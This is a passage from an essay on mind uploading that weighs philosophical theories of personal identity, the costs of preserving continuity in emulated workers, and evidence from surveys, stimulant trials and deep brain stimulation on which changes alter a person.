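An edit that made somebody care only about work might end that person's existence, but philosophers disagree about what makes a later mind the same person as an earlier one. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) describes three main kinds of theory: biological, psychological and closest-continuer.

### Accounts of survival

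On a biological theory, a person survives only as long as a particular brain or body does. Slicing the brain therefore kills the person, however well the emulation works, and later edits to the emulation cannot make that loss worse. On a psychological theory, a person survives as long as later memories, desires and character develop from earlier ones in the right way. An emulation could continue that process, provided it is conscious.

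On a closest-continuer theory, the survivor is whichever later being is most closely related to the original, as long as the relation is close enough. *Is Mind-Uploading Possible?* (Brown, 2024) defends this view and concludes that people could survive uploading. But if a company destroys a brain and starts a thousand identical emulations of it, none is closer to the original than the others, so on this view apparently nobody has survived.

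Chalmers cites a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34 percent favoured a psychological view and 17 percent a biological one. Asked about the body-copying machine that Shulman also discusses, 38 percent leaned towards survival and 31 percent towards death. Supporters of the psychological view favoured survival by 67 percent to 22, while supporters of the biological view favoured death by 70 percent to 12.

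Chalmers gives an argument for each side. Suppose a scanner copies Dave without harming him. The man who walks out of the scanner seems to be Dave, so the emulation is somebody else, and it is hard to see how killing the man would turn the emulation into Dave. Suppose instead that surgeons replace one percent of Dave's brain each month with circuits that do exactly the same job. No single month seems to end his life, so he should still exist after a hundred months, when nothing biological remains. Chalmers leans towards thinking that people would survive a destructive scan, though he would hesitate to have one himself, and he is more confident that they would survive gradual replacement.

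The gradual argument is weaker when the new parts work differently from the old ones. Chalmers thinks a person could survive even a change to a wholly different cognitive architecture, if each step kept reasonable psychological continuity with the one before. But a hundred months of improvements may leave Dave with little in common with the man he was at the start, whereas after a hundred months of exact replacement he thinks and behaves just as he would have done anyway.

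Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) provides a way to describe this drift. Parfit counts direct psychological connections, such as remembering an experience, acting on an earlier intention or keeping a belief. Two stages of a life are strongly connected if they share at least half as many connections as a normal person has from one day to the next. Continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connection. If each edit preserves 99 percent of the connections, about half of the original ones remain after 69 edits and 5 percent after 300. Continuity still holds, because each version is strongly connected to the one before it.

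Parfit thought that these relations matter, rather than identity, and that connectedness comes in degrees. On this view, it is a mistake to ask exactly when the person disappeared, because there may be nothing more to know than how much remains. Connections also fade in ordinary life. If 2 percent of the remaining connections faded each year, about 13 percent would be left after a century. An emulation could therefore drift far from the original volunteer during the long working life that Hanson expects, even if nobody edited it.

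Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, accepts that Parfit may be right about personal identity but warns that science could change people's minds. Before anyone knew about DNA, a man everyone treated as a child's father might simply have counted as the father. Genetics then supplied a further fact that many people care about, and a theory of consciousness might do the same for identity.

In *Personal Identity and Uploading*, Walker (2011) compares a person to a play. Shakespeare's manuscript of *Hamlet* is lost, but the play survives in every printed copy. Philosophers call the play a type and each copy a token. Walker argues that a destructive scan destroys the token, the particular body, but preserves the type, the psychology. Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes brain emulation, has published a similar argument that identity is an abstract pattern with no location.

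To show that the type can matter more, Walker imagines someone who will have a stroke within twelve hours, damaging their memory and intelligence. Aliens offer a healthy replica, but only one body may live. In an informal poll, most of the people Walker asked preferred the replica. If people would give up their bodies to avoid losing so much of their minds, they should also object to edits that remove as much as the stroke would.

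Walker's other main example is less convincing. In it, people discover that aliens have long been replacing every human body each night, yet these people go on caring for their children as before. A commenter in *Personal Identity and Uploading by Mark Walker*, a discussion on LessWrong, compares this to learning that gold jewellery had changed its atomic number while staying yellow, heavy and beautiful. People would still treat their rings as gold, and would conclude that atomic number was never what made them gold. Walker's characters would likewise conclude that keeping the same body was never what made someone the same person, but their conclusion is weak evidence about a world in which bodies do last.

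### Applying the accounts to Moravec's stages

Moravec expected uploads to drop the simulated body and raw sense processing, then replace inner mental processes with programs bought from AIs, and finally lose every trace of a body. The philosophical accounts differ widely on when in this process the person would be lost.

| Account | Where the person disappears |
|---|---|
| Biological | In the scanner, before any streamlining |
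| Psychological continuity | At any step abrupt enough to break the chain, or never |
| Chalmers on gradual change | Probably never, if every step is small |
| Closest continuer | When equally close copies exist, or when the changes leave too weak a relation |
| Walker's types and tokens | The token in the scanner, the type probably during the replacement of inner processes |
| Parfit's degrees | Little by little, with perhaps almost nothing left at the end |

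Walker's entry is uncertain because Walker doesn't say how much a person can change before becoming a different type, whereas a play can survive misprints but not a complete rewrite. Walker recommends uploading partly because it would allow enormous increases in intelligence, and these might be enough to turn the person into a different type.

Dropping the body may remove part of the self, even though it looks like the safest step. Hayworth (2010), in *Killed by bad philosophy*, identifies the self with a person's unique collection of memories, including learned skills and ways of perceiving. On this view, a pianist's self would lie partly in the circuits that control the hands. Replacing those circuits with a simpler program could remove part of that self even if every childhood memory remained.

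Replacing inner processes matters most for the psychological accounts, and its effect depends on which processes are replaced. If a lawyer bought a program to do arithmetic, nearly all of the lawyer's connections to the past would remain, but a program that decided what is worth doing could break many of them at once. Moravec may be right that the final product is no longer human, but it could still be the same person, since Chalmers's condition concerns continuity between stages, not resemblance to a human being.

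### Choosing without knowing which account is right

Volunteers would have to choose before anyone settled these questions. Agar (2011), in *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, argues that they should refuse. The philosopher John Searle holds that a computer only manipulates symbols and cannot understand anything. If he is right, uploading replaces a conscious person with an unconscious machine. Someone who is 80 percent sure that Searle is wrong still faces a 20 percent chance of death.

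Agar thinks the possible gains do not justify that risk. By the time uploading exists, medicine may offer very long lives and modest enhancements that leave the brain alive. Each further gain in intelligence would also be worth less to the person than the one before, just as most people would not value $100 million a hundred times as much as $1 million.

Agar's conclusion is firmer than the numbers justify. With a 20 percent risk of death, uploading is the better gamble if life as an upload is worth more than 1.25 times the life the person would otherwise have. A healthy person with centuries ahead might well refuse. Agar accepts that uploading could be rational for a dying person, who has little to lose.

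In *Searle's Wager*, the philosopher Neil Levy replies that a rule against doing anything that might entail death would forbid too much to guide action. Levy also thinks the risk is lower than Agar supposes. He takes no position on whether uploading would be rational, according to a commentary published by IEET, an institute that studies emerging technology. In *Ray Kurzweil and Uploading*, a LessWrong discussion of Agar's paper, a commenter objects that anyone can invent an undetectable risk on the other side, such as minds vanishing unless they upload. The comparison is hasty, because philosophers have offered serious arguments for Searle's risk and none for the invented one.

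Small probabilities can also favour uploading. Gustafsson and Kosonen argue in *Prudential Longtermism* that even a small chance of uploading or of halting ageing could outweigh a person's other self-interested considerations, because the extra life might be so long. Agar's claim about diminishing value is partly a defence against this reasoning.

No experiment could easily settle whether an emulation is conscious, because it would insist that it was either way. Chalmers argues that if replacing neurons with exact substitutes destroyed consciousness, consciousness would have to vanish when a single neuron was replaced or fade without the person noticing, and he finds both implausible. Agar takes unnoticed fading seriously and compares it to dementia in a patient whose electronic assistant hides every lapse. Agar also suggests that faster thinking might become unconscious, since the brain's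 fastest processes already are. But those processes are fast relative to the rest of the mind, and speeding up an entire emulation would leave the relative speeds unchanged.

Agar also worries that greater intelligence might leave a parent able to protect their children but no longer interested in doing so. This worry does not depend on Searle, since it applies even if the emulation is conscious and psychological theories of survival are correct. It applies most strongly to edits meant to make somebody care more about work.

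### What continuity costs

An employer who wanted a worker to remain the same person through a series of improvements would have to make them slowly, so that the worker could absorb each one and decide whether to keep it. If each edit adds 1 percent to output, and a cautious emulation accepts one a month while a rival accepts one a week, then after a subjective year the rival will be producing about 50 percent more than the cautious one.

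At a thousand times human speed, a subjective month takes 44 minutes, so the cautious emulation could complete 52 monthly edits in only 38 hours. Running it for that long would cost about $76,000 at the earlier price of $2 per subjective hour, even if it did no useful work in the meantime. Developers would have to do this work only once before making any number of copies, as Kent observes about improving efficiency. But they would have to repeat the trials for every new person, because an edit that suits one person may disturb another.

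Making changes to an emulated mind reversible requires storing earlier versions. Moravec's estimate of 10^15 bits for a brain comes to 125 terabytes, which would cost $2,500 to store at an assumed $20 per terabyte. A worker with many copies could afford to save a version before every important edit. The bigger drawback is that restoring an earlier version would lose everything the worker had learned since.

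Giving an emulation a familiar body and surroundings takes extra computing, because the operator must simulate them and the emulation's brain must interpret them. Suppose the simulation adds 10 percent to the cost of running the brain, and a third of the brain's own computation deals with sensation and movement. The brain then costs 1.5 times as much to run as a version without that third, and the simulation raises the total to 1.65 times.

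Intact memories and attachments mainly take up time that an emulation could spend working. If it spends an hour with family or friends for every four hours of work, its cost per working hour rises by a quarter. An employer could reduce this added cost by having one main copy keep up the relationships while a thousand short-lived copies worked. Each worker would still remember its family and might still miss them, which could lower its output.

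Respect for continuity would also limit deletion. An operator could pause a finished copy and store only its differences from the saved original. If a day's work changed 0.1 percent of the data, the differences would take up about 125 gigabytes and cost $2.50 to store at the same price. But a copy that nobody ever restarts is hardly better off than a deleted one, and a real promise to run it again would cost far more. Merging copies would avoid some deletions, but nobody knows how to do it. A worker with a thousand merged pasts might also have conflicting memories and promises, so a careful operator would merge few copies or none, and lose much of what the copies had learned.

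With these invented numbers, the body, the surroundings and the time with family together roughly double an emulation's cost. That would ruin an emulation that was only just breaking even, but it would make little difference to one that used 18 or 18,000 times as much computing as an AI, because that emulation couldn't compete even without these comforts.

The larger disadvantage of continuity is that it might rule out replacing inner processes. To match the AI's computing with the same output, the emulation that uses 18 times as much computation would have to cut 94 percent of it, and the one that uses 18,000 times as much would have to cut 99.994 percent. Some of these cuts might not change the person at all. If a simpler model of a neuron gives the same outputs as a detailed one, switching to it changes no memory or motive. If such cuts are not enough, engineers would have to change the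 thinking itself. Nobody knows how much computation they could remove before that point, so nobody can say whether a competitive emulation would need major personality alteration.

### Is continuity worth little?

Tyler's comment about continuity of consciousness, under *Ethical Injunctions*, has some medical support if taken literally. Hayworth describes an operation for dangerous brain aneurysms in which surgeons cool the patient to about 10°C and stop blood flow for up to an hour. Neurons stop communicating, yet many patients later live normal lives. Survival therefore doesn't seem to require an unbroken stream of experience, at least when the same brain restarts.

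Hayworth nevertheless wants people to have their brains preserved, so that someone can later upload their memories and skills. Parfit likewise thinks that identity as such matters little and that psychological connections matter a good deal. Someone who agrees with Tyler about the stream of consciousness can still have a strong reason to refuse an edit that removes their attachments.

Continuity also has market value, because the original's record would be a poor guide to how a drastically edited copy will behave. An employer might therefore prefer an unedited copy, even without caring whether the person would have survived the edit.

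Courts have a similar interest. Walker imagines a man who kills his rival and then steps into a machine that destroys and recreates him. If courts counted the replica as a new person, they could not punish him for the murder. Borrowers could escape their debts in the same way. A legal system that allowed copying would probably have to base some duties on psychological continuity, whatever philosophers concluded about survival.

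### Which changes people think destroy a person

*The Essential Moral Self* (2014), by Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols, reports five experiments on what people regard as essential to identity. In one, participants read about a man who had part of his brain replaced after an accident and, depending on the version, lost his moral conscience, his memories, his desires or his ability to recognise objects. Participants in other experiments considered drugs that altered a single trait, or an old friend who had changed over the years. Changes to moral character affected judgments of identity most. Memories, especially personal and emotional ones, were also fairly important, while basic perception mattered about as little as physical traits.

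Their later study, *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), surveyed 248 relatives of patients with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS). Frontotemporal dementia often impairs empathy and social behaviour, Alzheimer's typically begins with memory loss, and ALS mainly damages the nerves that control muscles. The relatives described the patients' symptoms and answered questions such as whether the patient ever seemed like a stranger.

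Relatives saw the greatest loss of identity in patients with frontotemporal dementia. Changes in moral traits were the main predictor of this perceived loss, and memory loss had no measurable effect of its own. The perceived loss also accounted statistically for the damage the diseases did to relationships. These results are correlations from a single survey, so a relative who felt hurt might have judged both the patient's morals and identity more harshly.

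Christina Starmans and Paul Bloom objected in *Nothing Personal* (2018) that such experiments confuse identity with similarity. People say "she's not the same person" about a friend who has changed, without believing the friend has died. Later experiments with a body-switch story asked participants which patient should die or live alone in a care home. Their choices also followed moral character, which suggests they were judging more than similarity. However, people's beliefs about survival can be wrong even when they are widely shared.

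The direction of a change matters too. Kevin Tobia found in *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015) that people were more likely to say someone had become a different person when he turned cruel than when he turned kind. In his essay on brain emulation, Tyler complained that human minds become angry and aggressive too easily and are liable to psychotic breaks. If his surgery gave somebody a calmer temper, their family might see them as the same person, improved.

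Many edits that would raise output, such as faster perception or a better memory for facts, also seem compatible with what most people mean by survival. The edits that threaten it would make a worker indifferent to family, unable to refuse an order or willing to deceive for an employer. The findings therefore give Tyler's argument only limited support, because they suggest that many useful edits could leave the person recognisable.

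### Drugs and difficult problems

Making a healthy mind more productive is harder than removing its apparent faults. In *Not So Smart?* (2023), Elizabeth Bowman and colleagues gave forty healthy young adults three stimulants (methylphenidate, dextroamphetamine and modafinil) and a placebo in separate sessions, without telling them which was which. In each session, participants tried to choose the most valuable set of items that would fit within a knapsack's weight limit. The many possible combinations make this hard even for a computer, and effort achieves little without a good strategy.

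On the drugs, people spent longer on the problems and tried more moves, but each move achieved less. Their chance of finding the best answer stayed at around 50 percent, but the average value of their knapsacks fell. People who did better than average on the placebo tended to do worse than average on the drugs, and vice versa. Regression towards the mean would bring good performers closer to the average but not normally put them below it. Bowman and colleagues attributed the reversal to more random strategies.

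A trial with chess players had a more mixed result. Andreas Franke and colleagues (2017), in *Methylphenidate, Modafinil, and Caffeine for Cognitive Enhancement in Chess*, gave 39 male players each of the three drugs and a placebo. The players thought for longer on the drugs and lost more games by running out of time. Across all 3,059 games, the drugs did not improve their results. When the researchers excluded games lost on time and adjusted for game length, players did better on modafinil and methylphenidate. The drugs may have improved the players' moves but made them worse at judging when to stop thinking.

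Stimulants show small benefits on simpler tests. In *Prescription Stimulants' Effects on Healthy Inhibitory Control, Working Memory, and Episodic Memory* (2015), Irena Ilieva, Cayce Hook and Martha Farah combined 48 studies with a total of 1,409 participants. Partly because the published studies seemed to favour positive results, they concluded that stimulants probably improve healthy people's thinking only modestly.

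The result for the best performers is the most worrying one for emulations, because employers would copy exceptional people, and an edit that helps an average mind may damage what makes an exceptional one good. The study tested only forty people on one kind of puzzle, so it is weak evidence for that conclusion, but it does show that greater effort can hide a decline in the quality of work.

### Electrodes and personality

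Deep brain stimulation resembles editing a mind more closely than medication does. Surgeons implant electrodes in the brain, most often to treat movement problems in Parkinson's disease, and doctors can adjust the current or turn it off. In *Neurosurgery in Parkinson Disease* (2006), Michael Schüpbach and colleagues followed 29 patients. Their movement improved, but 19 reported feeling strange or unfamiliar to themselves. Only nine of the 16 who had jobs before the operation went back to work.

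Catharine Lewis and colleagues (2015) asked a similar question in *Subjectively Perceived Personality and Mood Changes Associated with Subthalamic Stimulation in Patients with Parkinson's Disease*. One year after surgery, six of 27 patients thought their personality had changed, while ten of 23 caregivers thought the patient's had. The caregivers may have noticed changes that the patients missed, or they may have been reacting to how the relationship had shifted now that the patient needed less help.

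Researchers disagree about how often deep brain stimulation changes personality. Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen reviewed more than 1,500 articles in *Deflating the "DBS Causes Personality Changes" Bubble* (2018). They found many theoretical discussions of the danger but few first-hand studies, and many of the reports described single patients. Parkinson's disease can itself alter personality, and doctors usually reduce patients' medication after the operation, so it is hard to isolate the effect of the stimulation.

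Individual cases still show that a local change can have wide effects. In 2004, Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a Dutch patient whose mania under stimulation did not respond to medication. With the current off, he was calm and able to make decisions, but so disabled that he was confined to bed. Doctors asked him to choose while the current was off, and he chose to have it on and live in a psychiatric hospital.

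In 2014, Mariska Mantione and colleagues reported that another patient, treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder, had developed a passion for the songs of Johnny Cash. He lost interest in them whenever the stimulator stopped. Both cases suggest that some changes in motive are reversible, though nobody planned either change.

### What carries over to emulations

Emulation would make such experiments much more powerful. An ordinary trial comparing two groups needs about 390 people in each for an 80 percent chance of detecting an improvement of 0.2 standard deviations. Much of the variation comes from differences between people. If experimenters used copies of one person, and that person's results had half the standard deviation of a normal group's, they would need only about 98 copies in each group. Testing both groups for eight hours would cost about $3,100 at $2 per subjective hour for each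 copy. Every copy could start from the same moment, so differences in earlier practice or mood would not distort the comparison.

Side effects that appear slowly would take more computing to find. Running the same 196 copies for a subjective year would cost about $3.4 million and take nine hours at a thousand times human speed. At $2,000 per subjective hour, it would cost $3.4 billion. Cheap emulations could therefore be tested far more carefully than expensive ones, even though the expensive ones would have a greater need for edits that reduce their computing.

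Some of the medical evidence may not apply to emulations. Drugs act through chemistry that present designs for human brain emulation mostly leave out, and electrodes affect every cell near them, while someone editing an emulation might be able to change only selected connections. The failure of stimulants to help with hard problems is therefore weak evidence against more precise edits, but better evidence against assuming that more effort or motivation will increase output.

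Tests on copies would also miss some of what relatives notice. A copy that works alone at a thousand times human speed never has to comfort a child or keep a promise to a friend. Experimenters could run emulated companions at the same speed, but this would add to the cost, and the companions might not know the original well enough to see what had gone wrong. Even a precise result from copies of one person might not hold for anyone else.

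Backups protect the original better than they protect the edited copy. If an edit goes wrong, the operator can restart the earlier version, but this does not undo what the edited copy did or help that copy, which may want to continue. The Dutch patient's doctors had only one man to consult, and they asked him when his judgment was clear. An operator could do the same by showing the unedited emulation a record of its edited copy's life and asking whether it accepted the change. But an operator could also ask a thousand fresh copies, each in a different way, keep the one that agreed, and delete the rest.
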